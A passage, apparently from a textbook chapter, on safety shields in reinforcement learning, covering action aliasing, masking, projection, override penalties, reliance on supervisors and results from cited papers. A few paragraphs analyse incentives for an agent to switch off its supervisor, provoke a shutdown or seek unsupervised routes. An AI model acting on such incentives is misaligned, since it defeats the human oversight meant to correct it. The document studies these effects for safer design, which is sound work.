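Even a correct gradient can carry too little information. If the bridge shield replaces "run" with "walk", both choices earn 6 and the true gradient at the uniform policy is $(\tfrac59, \tfrac59, -\tfrac{10}{9})$, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. Mapping many unsafe choices to one executed action is called action aliasing.

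When different proposals lead to the same executed action, the agent can't learn from the return which proposal is better. In the bridge example, this does no harm while the shield is on, because both choices lead to the best safe action. With a projection, it can hide a better action. Suppose a torque of 10 earns a return of 2, and the return rises to 5 as the torque falls to 6. The projection changes proposals of 12, 14 and 20 to 10, so they all earn 2, and an agent that proposes 14 sees no difference when it lowers its proposal slightly.

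*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two ways of building the same shield into an actor-critic algorithm and shows that aliasing affects them at different points.

One approach treats the shield as part of the environment. The algorithm needs no changes, and the critic estimates the value of each proposed action. If the shield lowers every proposal above 10 to 10, those proposals all lead to the same return, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. The critic's slope at 14 is then zero, and an actor that proposes 14 is no longer updated.

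In the second, the shield is the last layer of the policy. The critic estimates only the values of executed actions, and its slope at 10 correctly points towards less torque. To update the actor, the algorithm passes that slope back through the shield by multiplying it by the shield's matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian (the $M$ of Gros and colleagues). For a torque beyond its limit, this matrix is zero, so again the actor doesn't change. With several action dimensions, the matrix is rank-deficient, so it removes the gradient's components in some directions and keeps others. At a corner, where two limits meet, it can remove them all.

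Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same best achievable return, and that all unsafe actions on a line perpendicular to a flat boundary of the safe set project to the same point and so have the same value. Both proofs assume that the safe actions form a convex set, which ensures that each proposed action has only one nearest safe action.

The two designs differ because a real critic is never exact. In the first design, a neural network usually smooths out the corner where the values become flat, and any remaining slope can push the actor back towards the safe actions or in the wrong direction. In the second design, the Jacobian's zero is exact, so no slope remains to push the actor back.

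Markgraf and colleagues trained a critic for one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor, then updated a proposed action 50 times. Without a shield, the action reached the best one, which was safe. With the shield in the environment, the action stayed outside the safe set, and its projection was not the best safe action. With the shield in the policy, the action made no progress perpendicular to the safety limit. In a navigation example, the best safe action lay on the boundary of the safe set. There, updates with the shield in the environment reached an unsafe action that projected to the best safe one, while updates with the shield in the policy got stuck at a corner.

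### When the two designs are identical

The difference between the designs can also disappear, as it does in A2C. A2C uses a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates how good a state is without taking an action as input. It evaluates an action by comparing the rewards that followed with the critic's values for the states visited. Those rewards and states are the same wherever the designer places the boundary between policy and environment, and both designs use the log-probability of the proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting weights and the same data, every update is identical.

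Aliasing remains, but random proposals sometimes avoid it. If the torque policy has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2, about one proposal in 44 falls below 10 and shows that less torque brings more reward. The gradient is unbiased, but most samples contain no information about that improvement.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated tasks:

- keeping a pendulum upright
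- balancing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane
- steering a robot to a goal past three obstacles
- running a building's battery and heat pump at low cost while keeping the indoor temperature near a target

The experiments used A2C and TD3, a deterministic actor-critic algorithm whose critic takes the action as input. Each version had seven training runs, each evaluated on ten random seeds. The table gives mean returns without any remedy for aliasing, and returns closer to zero are better. The last column is TD3's training time with the shield in the policy, as a multiple of its time with the shield in the environment.

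| Task | TD3, shield in environment | TD3, shield in policy | A2C, either design | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −177.1 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −66.1 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −19.5 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −14.1 | 12.3 |

With A2C, the two designs gave matching results, as expected from the proof. With TD3, putting the shield in the environment did clearly better on three tasks, and the pendulum results were too close to separate. Several runs with the shield in the policy never converged, which accounts for much of that design's poor average. The returns vary widely between runs and seeds, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

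A2C's pendulum result shows that two equivalent designs can both learn badly. After training, the shield still intervened about 170 times per episode with A2C, but almost never with TD3 when the shield was in the environment. On the navigation task, A2C did better than either version of TD3.

The extra computation, roughly 3 to 12 times as much, comes from differentiating the projection at every update. It was smallest for navigation, where the shield only checks whether a point lies in a set. In the other three tasks, the shield must check whether the whole set of possible next states lies inside another set. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster software to reduce this difference. They also found that penalties and extra loss terms, covered in the next section, often improve both designs. With these additions, TD3 with the shield in the policy can match or beat the simpler design.

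The theory covers algorithms that follow the policy gradient theorem directly. It excludes PPO and soft actor-critic, two of the most widely used algorithms, because their additional features would need separate derivations.

### Masking changes the policy itself

Masking avoids aliasing because the agent never chooses a forbidden action. In a neural network, the usual method is to replace the logit of each forbidden action with a very large negative number before computing the softmax, which makes the action's probability practically zero.

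Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that masking also changes the gradient. The output no longer depends on a forbidden action's original logit, so the derivative for that logit is zero. In their example, four actions have equal logits, each earns a reward of 1, and the agent samples the first. The ordinary update is $(0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25)$. If the third action is forbidden, the update becomes $(0.67, -0.33, 0, -0.33)$. Masking is differentiable because, for any given state, it either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the update is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy.

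Masking "run" at Bridge leaves "walk" and "turn back" with a probability of 1/2 each and an average return of 3.5. The gradient for "run", "walk" and "turn back", in that order, is $(0, \tfrac54, -\tfrac54)$. It was $(-\tfrac59, \tfrac{10}{9}, -\tfrac59)$ when "run" was replaced with "turn back". Both learners find the best safe policy, but only the one trained with replacement learns to avoid running, because the gradient for "run" is zero under masking.

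A programmer can easily make the mistake of sampling from the masked probabilities but updating with the unmasked ones. At Bridge, the average update is then $(-\tfrac76, \tfrac{11}{6}, -\tfrac23)$. This is the same as the executed-action error, because the update uses the log-probability from a policy that did not produce the action. A baseline equal to the exact average return of 3.5 would restore the correct average update, but a learned baseline only approximates that value.

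Huang and Ontañón tested both versions using PPO in a simple strategy game in which workers gather resources, on maps from 4 by 4 to 24 by 24 cells, with four runs for each setting. The agent had to pick a cell containing a unit to command, and usually only two cells held a unit it could use, so the chance of picking one at random fell from 12.5% on the smallest map to 0.3% on the largest.

Correct masking earned a return of 40 on every map. The mistaken version earned about as much on the three larger maps and more on the smallest, where it learned to gather resources on the far side. But its policy changed far more between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. The bug may therefore go unnoticed on an easy task. Agents that were only penalised for invalid choices reached 40 on the smallest map with the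 best penalty, but no more than 1 on the larger maps.

An agent trained with a mask learns nothing about forbidden actions, so its performance can fall when the mask is removed. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. The agents kept some useful behaviour but chose many invalid units.

### Restricting the maximum

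Q-learning has no policy gradient, but masking creates a similar consistency problem in its update. The target contains the highest value available in the next state, and if the agent can only choose from the safe actions, the maximum should cover only those:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

With an unrestricted maximum, an untested starting estimate for "run" could inflate the value of the bridge, as it did when the supervisor stopped every run. The restricted maximum is 6 regardless of the starting estimate.

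*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies this rule to an aircraft that controls its angle of attack and throttle. As with the water tank, an offline calculation produces a list of permitted actions. The learner uses the same list when choosing actions and when updating. Rastgoftar adopts this design because of earlier work on the optimistic bias that inconsistent masking causes.

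Gros and colleagues reach the same conclusion for projection. Suppose the torque limit is 10, and torques of 14, 10 and 6 are worth 8, 2 and 5. If the agent picks 14, the shield projects it to 10 and the agent gets 2, when it could have got 5 by picking 6. The safe action nearest to the best unsafe one is not generally the best safe action, so they recommend searching the safe set directly, both to choose an action and to compute the target. The learned values outside the safe set may also be wrong, because no data come from there.

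This restriction can give the agent a reason to disable the shield. Q-learning on executed actions was unaffected by the supervisor who misses one run in ten because its maximum included "run", which made the bridge worth 10. With "run" removed from the maximum, the supervised bridge is worth 6, so the agent will prefer a plan worth 9 that involves switching off the supervisor, if one is available. A designer should therefore restrict the maximum when the shield is permanent and the agent cannot interfere with it, but should be more careful when the agent is meant to be indifferent to interruption.

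### Valid actions that disappear

Without a mask, the agent has to learn from experience that certain actions are useless. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that this can also make the agent less likely to choose those actions in states where they are useful. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor to a staircase. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so each update there lowers its probability. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase with much the same features, these updates also lower the probability of descending at the staircase before the agent has ever been there.

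They prove a bound for a softmax policy whose logits are linear in a list of state features $\phi(s)$. Let $s^*$ be an unvisited state in which action $a$ is valid. The first condition of the theorem is that $a$ is strictly worse than some valid action in every visited state. The second is that the features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, weighted by how strongly each pushes $a$ down. If there are $n$ equally likely actions at the start, then after $T$ updates

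$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau < T} \eta\, \phi(s^*)^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\, \pi_\tau(a \mid s)\, |A_\tau(s,a)|\, \phi(s) \,\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A_\tau$ is the advantage and the average is over visited states. With four actions and $K_T = 5$, a probability that began at 25% can be no higher than 0.17%.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe this suppression as growing exponentially with training steps, but the bound is exponential in $K_T$, which is a weaker claim. Each term of $K_T$ contains the probability of choosing $a$ in the visited states, so the updates that suppress $a$ shrink as it becomes rare there. If all states had the same features, the bound would fall no faster than roughly $1/T$, though that can still be enough to stop an agent from discovering a staircase.

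Designers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. The paper proves that this bonus keeps the probability at or above $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. For $r_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $e^{-10000}$, which is too small to offer any protection. A larger bonus raises the bound but makes the agent waste more time on useless actions.

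The same mechanism can affect an agent that trains with a post-shield and records the actions it chose. Suppose a robot trains on many old bridges, where the shield turns it back whenever it chooses to run, and later reaches a new bridge where running is safe. Each update on the old bridges lowered the logit for "run", by 5/9 in the uniform example. If the network represents old and new bridges similarly, the probability of running may be almost zero by the time the robot reaches the new one. Masking would have left the logit unchanged. If the shield had replaced "run" with "walk", both choices would have led to the same reward, so the theorem's first condition would have failed and the theorem would not have predicted suppression.

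This could explain the results without a mask in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, but random exploration also becomes much harder on larger maps, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Masking prevents the suppression but does not train the network to recognise when an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.8 between the features of states where an action is valid and those where it is not. Training the network to predict validity as well lowered the correlation to about 0.4. After training, an agent that used its own predicted masks scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 for one that used the true masks. When the true masks were removed, performance collapsed in their agents trained with ordinary masking, a worse outcome than Huang and Ontañón saw.

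A slightly wrong prediction matters more when the forbidden action is dangerous than it does in a game. The 2% loss in score measures only performance, so a designer would also need to know how often the predicted mask let a harmful action through.

### Comparing the three types of override

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking, as well as different ways of recording an override, on two benchmark tasks. Replacement was the easiest to implement for continuous actions. Projection was complex to implement and intervened more often than replacement, so they advise against it. Masking was easy to implement and performed well when actions formed a list. They know of no efficient general method for masking continuous actions when the safe set is far from a box with a separate range for each action dimension.

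The higher intervention rate under projection is consistent with aliasing. A projected action is on the edge of the safe set, often close to what the agent proposed, and the agent learns little about how to propose safe actions. But a small correction can also leave the system close to its limits, where the next proposal is more likely to need correcting. The comparison doesn't show which effect was larger.

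The best way to record an override depended on its type. Adding a penalty to the record of an unsafe choice worked best overall, especially with projection. Recording the executed action, with or without the chosen one, improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest a reason for this difference. A replacement action usually lies further from the agent's proposal, so the agent's own policy is less likely to have produced it. The torque policy has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2, so its density at the projected torque of 10 is about 14% of its peak. If a failsafe controller sends 0 instead, the density there is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ of the peak. An on-policy algorithm treats the recorded action as a sample from its current policy, which is slightly wrong for the projected torque and much further from the truth for the failsafe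 torque.

Under projection, the executed-action update is biased but can still help, because it moves the policy's mean in a direction where the average return is nearly flat. The mean moves towards 10, and so towards the safe set, when the baseline-adjusted reward is positive, and further away when it is negative. An unbiased estimate avoids this error but may be almost zero. Learning can therefore be faster with the biased update on a particular task, with no guarantee that the same will hold on another.

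These results come from only two tasks, and the theorem about perfect shields gives no reason to prefer any of the three types. The results are better evidence about ease of use and speed of learning than about the best performance each type allows.

### Which action should the critic learn from?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on executed actions. Otherwise, if the agent chooses "run" but an override substitutes another action that earns a reward of 1, the critic wrongly attributes that reward to running.

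But "run, 1" correctly describes what happens when the learner chooses to run with this shield in place, and Oh and colleagues' convergence theorem covers learners that record experience this way.

If a critic learns from executed actions, then when updating the actor, the algorithm must pass the actor's proposed action through the shield before estimating its value. Otherwise, the update relies on estimates for blocked actions, which no data have corrected. The algorithm must also shield the next action in the critic's target, or those estimates will distort the values of earlier actions too. Markgraf and colleagues include both steps when they put the shield in the policy.

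The textbook's advice has no effect on the critic in A2C and other algorithms whose critic takes only the state. The stored action matters in the log-probability term of the actor's update, where using the action the policy chose keeps the gradient unbiased. Following the advice by overwriting the stored action everywhere would therefore bias the actor's gradient without improving the critic.

Conrad and colleagues avoid the choice by dropping overridden steps from the actor's update. This is unbiased if the override doesn't depend on what the agent chose, as when a pilot takes over a drone because of nearby traffic. The agent's proposal then has no effect on what follows, so its average contribution to the gradient is already zero. If a shield reacts to the agent's choice, dropping those steps can bias the update. At Bridge, with every run blocked and a baseline of 8/3, it gives the gradient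 $(-\tfrac{5}{27}, \tfrac{25}{27}, -\tfrac{20}{27})$. The penalty for choosing "run" shrinks to a third of its true size, because the discarded steps are the ones where the agent chose "run" and earned only 1.

In experiments, neither learning from proposed actions nor learning from executed actions is clearly better. Markgraf and colleagues' TD3 did better on three of four tasks when the critic learned from proposed actions, but the two designs also differ in how the gradient reaches the actor, so the critic's data may not be the cause. Krasowski and colleagues found that recording executed actions helped with one type of override and hurt with another. For a shield that will never change, learning from proposed actions is the simpler starting point, and a designer who uses projection should check whether the agent has stopped improving outside the safe set.

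Learning from executed actions becomes more attractive if the shield may change. Suppose an engineer alters the bridge shield so that it replaces "run" with "walk" instead of "turn back". A critic trained on the agent's choices still assigns "run" a value of 1 and needs new data to correct this to 6. A critic trained on executed actions already has the right values for "walk" and "turn back", so the learner only has to pass each proposal through the new shield and look up the value of the resulting action.

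## Penalties for being overridden and reliance on the shield

An override that replaces "run" with "walk" leaves the agent with a good reward, so the agent has little reason to stop choosing "run". Suppose the bridge supervisor makes this replacement nine times in ten and misses the tenth. On average, choosing "run" then earns

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$$

while choosing "walk" earns 6. A learner that counts the override therefore chooses "run" every time. After the supervisor leaves, it makes the same choice and runs on every crossing instead of one in ten. Reliance is this learned habit of choosing unsafe actions because the supervisor corrects them.

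The original supervisor, who substituted "turn back", didn't cause reliance in such a learner, because choosing "run" earned only 1.9. A gentler substitute action is better for the task but removes that deterrent. Designers usually address this with an intervention penalty, subtracting an amount $h$ from the reward whenever the supervisor overrides the agent.

### How large the penalty has to be

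With the penalty, choosing "run" is worth $6.4 - 0.9h$. This is less than 6 only if $h$ exceeds 4/9. If the supervisor misses a fraction $m$ of the runs, the condition becomes

$$h > \frac{4m}{1-m}$$

A supervisor who misses half the runs needs a penalty above 4, and one who misses nine in ten needs a penalty above 36.

If the supervisor never misses, both choices earn 6 without a penalty, so any positive penalty makes "walk" the better choice. But if the penalty is tiny, a learner with noisy estimates may take a very long time to find the difference. At $h = 0.01$, for example, "run" is worth 5.99 and "walk" is worth 6.

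The penalty also has to apply to the chosen action. A Q-learner that records executed actions would store most of its attempts to run as "walk, $6 - h$", so the penalty would lower its estimate for walking and leave its estimate for running at 10. Krasowski and colleagues' option of storing two records avoids this by putting the penalty on the chosen action.

### Constant penalties, proportional penalties and ending the episode

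Each kind of penalty gives the learner a different objective.

| When the supervisor overrides the agent | What the learner maximises |
|---|---|
| subtract a constant $h$ | return minus $h$ times the expected number of overrides |
| subtract $\alpha$ times the squared change to the action | return minus $\alpha$ times the expected total of squared changes |
| end the episode | reward collected before the first override |

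A constant penalty is the same for a slight excess and a reckless one. Suppose a shield limits a motor's torque to 10 but misses one excess in ten, and each unit of torque above 10 that gets through adds 1.8 to the reward. The motor can produce at most 20. If each override carries a penalty $h$, proposing $10 + x$ gains $0.18x$ on average and loses $0.9h$ in penalties. If $h$ is above 2, the agent stays within the limit. If $h$ is below 2, it proposes 20, as it would without a penalty.

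A proportional penalty amounts to $0.9\alpha x^2$, and the best excess is $x = 0.1/\alpha$. The agent proposes 11 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10.1 at $\alpha = 1$. The excess shrinks as $\alpha$ grows but never disappears, because the penalty for a very small excess is smaller than the gain. But the penalty does give the learner a slope that points back towards the safe actions, which also counteracts action aliasing.

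Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found in *Safety Filtering While Training* that penalising the squared change to the action worked best in their experiments. They argue that an optimal policy would then never propose an action that the shield corrects, because it would incur the penalty without the action being executed. This holds only if the shield corrects every unsafe action.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine two forms. Their shield uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from breaking a safety rule. For a robot near an obstacle, this is its clearance, and the shield caps the speed of approach at a fixed multiple of that clearance. In their navigation task, changing the robot's velocity by $x$ costs it

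$$100\,\left(x + 1 - e^{-4x^2}\right)$$

The first term keeps growing with the correction, and the rest levels off at 100. A correction of 0.5 is penalised by about 113, whereas a full-speed step straight towards the goal is rewarded with 20.

If an override ends the episode, the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, and this loss automatically acts as the penalty. On the bridge, the agent loses the 6 for walking, so choosing "run" is worth only $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. But if the remaining rewards are negative, the agent gains by provoking an override, just as it can gain by getting itself shut down. The designer can prevent this by adding a large enough final penalty or by keeping all ordinary rewards at zero or above.

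### When a penalty makes the agent too cautious

A penalty discourages everything that leads to overrides, including safe actions that the supervisor stops by mistake. Suppose the bridge supervisor still turns nine runs in ten into walks, but also turns back one in ten agents that choose to walk. "Walk" is then worth $5.5 - 0.1h$. Any penalty between 1.125 and 15 makes the agent walk, and a higher penalty makes it take the bypass.

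If the supervisor turns back three walkers in ten, no penalty works:

| Penalty $h$ | "Run" | "Walk" | Bypass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4 | bridge, run |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4 | bridge, run |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4 | bypass |

Walking earns 4.5 before penalties and is the best safe plan, but the agent never picks it. Any penalty large enough to stop the agent from running also makes walking worse than the bypass, because false alarms incur the penalty when the agent walks.

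With a perfect shield, the penalty does not, in principle, change the best achievable return, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing whatever action the shield would have executed.

Random exploration can still make the learner cautious. If the best torque is exactly at the limit of 10 and the policy's proposals have a standard deviation of 2, half of them exceed the limit when the mean is 10. The proportional penalty then averages $2\alpha$ per step, so the learner moves its mean below 10. This margin is unnecessary if the final policy always uses its mean, much as Sarsa's detour from the cliff is unnecessary once exploration stops.

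Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, saw a strong effect of this kind when they applied Yang and colleagues' penalty to simulated robots that had to cross an arena together. With three robots and four obstacles, the robots reached between 0% and 12% of their goals, and keeping the shield on did not help. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that every route through the crowd passes close to something, so the penalty discourages all of them. The penalty didn't make the robots safe either, since those that controlled their acceleration still collided in 44% to 67% of episodes without the shield. Gadipudi and colleagues had rebuilt this rival method on a different learning algorithm, so the original might do better.

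A penalty can also push an agent away from supervision. Suppose the supervisor turns back one walker in ten and $h = 5$. Walking across the supervised bridge is then worth 5.5 before penalties but only 5 after them, so the agent would do better to take an unsupervised crossing that earns 5.2.

Designers who intend to keep the shield can avoid these problems by leaving the penalty out, as Zhang and colleagues do.

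### Advantage-based intervention

Punishing unsafe choices guarantees nothing about the final policy in Alshiekh and colleagues' set-up. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, work out when a penalty does give a guarantee. Their method, SAILR, has a backup policy $\mu$, such as braking, and an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the probability that the agent eventually fails if it takes action $a$ and $\mu$ takes over from there. Later failures count for less, as later rewards do. The supervisor intervenes when

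$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

so it compares the risk of the agent's action with the risk of handing over immediately. If braking now carries a 2% risk and the agent's action a 30% risk, the difference is 0.28. If the robot is already falling and will crash whatever it does, both risks are 1, the difference is 0, and the supervisor stays out. A fixed cap on risk would block every action in that state without preventing the crash.

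When the supervisor intervenes, the backup policy takes control of the real robot, but the learner's data record its own chosen action as earning a reward of −1 and leading to a terminal state. The learner never sees what the backup policy did or earned.

The penalty used by Wagener and colleagues removes the cause of reliance. They assume ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, so the bridge rewards need to be divided by 10. If the supervisor stops every attempt to run, "run" is then worth −1 and "walk" 0.6, whether the supervisor substitutes walking or turning back.

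The best policy for this surrogate problem never triggers an intervention. If a policy did trigger one, replacing the blocked action with an allowed one would swap a reward of −1 for rewards of at least 0. The argument requires every state to have at least one allowed action. Wagener and colleagues' rule ensures this whenever $\eta \ge 0$, because the least risky action can't be riskier than the backup policy.

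If the penalty for being overridden is too small, an agent can learn to rely on the supervisor. Suppose the agent can earn a reward of 1 by entering a state whose only action is blocked, or stay away and earn 0. If the block brings a penalty of 1 one step later and $\gamma = 0.99$, entering is worth $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, so the agent enters, and without the supervisor it then fails. A larger penalty would fix this case, but the required size grows with the delay between the reward and the blocked action. With a delay of 500 steps, the penalty has to exceed 152.

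### The guarantee without the supervisor

Suppose the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the surrogate problem. Wagener and colleagues prove that, when it runs without the supervisor,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\eta + \sigma}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\pi^*$ is any policy the designer chooses for comparison, $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the supervisor would have intervened on it, and $s_0$ is the starting state. The number $\sigma$ limits how far $\bar Q$ may understate the risk in a single step. Both probabilities give less weight to later events.

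The safety bound follows from splitting the paths to failure into two groups. The first contains paths on which the supervisor would never have stepped in, and removing the supervisor does not make these more likely. The second contains paths on which it would have stepped in. Each such intervention incurs a penalty of at least 1 in the surrogate problem, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes these paths with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A larger penalty makes the second group rarer but weakens the bound on performance.

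With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns can reach 100. A policy whose return is 1 below the best has $\varepsilon = 1$, and the bound is then consistent with it failing every time. Wagener and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.08 in one experiment, which adds 8 to a bound on a probability. The theorem identifies what makes a policy safe without its supervisor, but at these settings it can't guarantee that a trained policy is safe.

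The first bound shows how much performance can be lost because of the supervisor. If the supervisor would often have stopped the best policy, the learner may never find a policy as good. The loss disappears if the best policy is perfectly safe and the supervisor uses the lowest achievable risks with $\eta = 0$, which agrees with Oh and colleagues' result for perfect shields.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on two simulated robots. A point robot received reward for moving fast around a circle but had to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, received its forward speed as reward and had to keep one part of its body between two heights. The comparison methods, including CPO, limited expected costs.

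On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR had fewer violations in training, higher returns and safer final policies than the comparison methods. One of the SAILR versions used a model in which the robot had half its true mass. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training, and its final returns were comparable to CPO's.

In one version on the half-cheetah, the supervisor predicted a single step ahead and intervened if the body part was about to leave a slightly narrowed range of heights. The robot broke no rule in training but was consistently unsafe once the supervisor was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the robot could reach states in which every action was blocked, so it could not learn a safe one from the penalty. Supervisors that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without them.

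### Measurements with and without the shield

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how reliance on the shield changes with the size of the penalty. They used PPO to train agents to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure-eight within five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path exactly would break the limits. The shield simulated the next moments of flight and changed the agent's command as little as it could. The shielded agents began every episode in a state from which the shield could keep them safe. The researchers trained each version five times, and a perfect return was 250.

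| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No shield, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Shield, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Shield, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Shield, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Shield, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the policy had the highest return with the shield but was almost useless without it. At $\alpha = 10$, its return with the shield was 3.4 lower, but it kept its average return when the shield was removed, although that return varied widely. The returns with the shield had standard deviations of around 14, so their ranking is uncertain, but the collapse without the shield at the two lowest penalties is far too large to be chance. This collapse also shows that a small positive penalty can fail to break the tie in training, even though it would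 in theory.

A policy can earn a high return without the shield and still be unsafe. Every policy broke the limits when the shield was removed, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the shield even for policies trained with a penalty for corrections.

During shielded training, the agent broke the limits on about 0.2% of steps, compared with 83% when it trained with neither shield nor penalty. The remaining violations came from relaxing the limits so that the shield could always find a solution. With all the changes in place, the agent needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, but each step took five times as long to compute, which doubles the total time in a fast simulator. In the more detailed simulator used for the hardware tests, shielded steps took only about 14% longer.

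On a real Crazyflie quadcopter, with the shield on, the best policy trained with a shield averaged 316.1 out of 375 over five flights. Policies trained without a shield averaged 263.5 with no penalty and 311.7 with a penalty for violations. A penalty alone could therefore account for most of the improvement over the policy trained with neither.

Yang and colleagues separated the two effects in their navigation task, using 1,000 random test environments. The table shows the share of environments in which the robot reached its goal.

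| Training | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shield nor penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the shield, the policy trained with only a shield did worse than one that had never had a shield. Adding the penalty prevented most of this drop. Training with both the shield and the penalty scored only 0.8 points higher than training with the penalty alone, a difference that could be due to chance, though the shield did prevent collisions during training. The difference grew to 4.1 points when Yang and colleagues also added random disturbances to the robot's motion.

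### States the shield keeps out of training

Reliance on the shield causes only some of the problems that appear when the shield is removed. The shield also keeps the agent out of dangerous states, so the agent never practises getting out of them, and penalising its unsafe choices doesn't give it that practice.

Gadipudi and colleagues tested this with three robots and four obstacles. They trained SAC, which records the proposed actions, behind a shield and without a penalty for overrides. Once the shield was removed, the robots reached all their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes. With Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from the actions that the robots executed, they collided in 8%. When either policy controlled 16 robots, they collided in every episode, because neither policy had been trained on such crowded states.

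Their remedy is to distil the shield into the policy, which means training the policy to imitate the shield's output. The computer generates states in which robots are near, and moving towards, an obstacle, a wall or each other, so no robot has to enter those states. For each state, it calculates the action the shield would allow and trains the policy to produce that action.

| Training behind the shield | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
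|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2% |

With 16 robots, distillation alone was the safest method but reached only 92.6% of goals, compared with 99.6% for IQL combined with distillation. Distillation alone imitates a fixed controller and gets no reward that could help it outperform that controller.

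Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small imitation errors don't build up. The shield allows an approach speed of $\kappa$ times the clearance, and each obstacle has a safety margin of $\rho$ around it. If the policy only ever exceeds the allowed speed by less than $\kappa\rho$, the robot never collides. With $\kappa = 2$ per second and a margin of 5 centimetres, the excess can be anything less than 10 centimetres per second at every step. The allowed speed falls as the robot gets closer, so an excess within this bound can use up only part of the margin.

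This proof covers robots that set their velocity directly. The robots in the table control their acceleration, which adds an error term that can use up most of the margin. The evidence for their safety is therefore experimental. Across both kinds of robot and three layouts, the distilled policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Versions that observed the whole arena collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded layout, where they cut through narrow gaps instead of waiting. In 17 of 18 flights with real Crazyflies and no shield, every drone reached its goal without contact.

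### A shield added only at deployment

A designer can also train without a shield and add one afterwards. This keeps the policy from learning to rely on the shield, but also from learning how the shield responds. In the quadrotor experiment, adding the shield reduced the plain policy's return from 222.1 to 200.2. Its motor commands also changed more than twice as fast as those of the policy trained with the shield at $\alpha = 1$, an effect Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call "chattering".

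A shielded agent can also stop altogether. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent on a small grid with Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns from simulated steps in a learned model of the environment. They then put new obstacles in the agent's way and added a shield that replaced any unsafe move with "stop". The agent walked up to an obstacle and stayed there for good. Its policy was fixed, so each time the shield stopped it, it was in the same state as before and chose to go forward again.

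Jin and colleagues let the agent plan around the shield. When the policy is about to do something unsafe, the program copies the nearby part of the Q-table and updates the copy by simulating moves with the shield in place. The agent picks its next move from the copy. When the program checked only the current move, the agent still got caught in a loop. When the program looked one step further ahead, the agent reached the goal by a path about 6% longer than the shortest. Part of the extra length came from occasional random moves, which the researchers kept so that the agent could escape any remaining loops.

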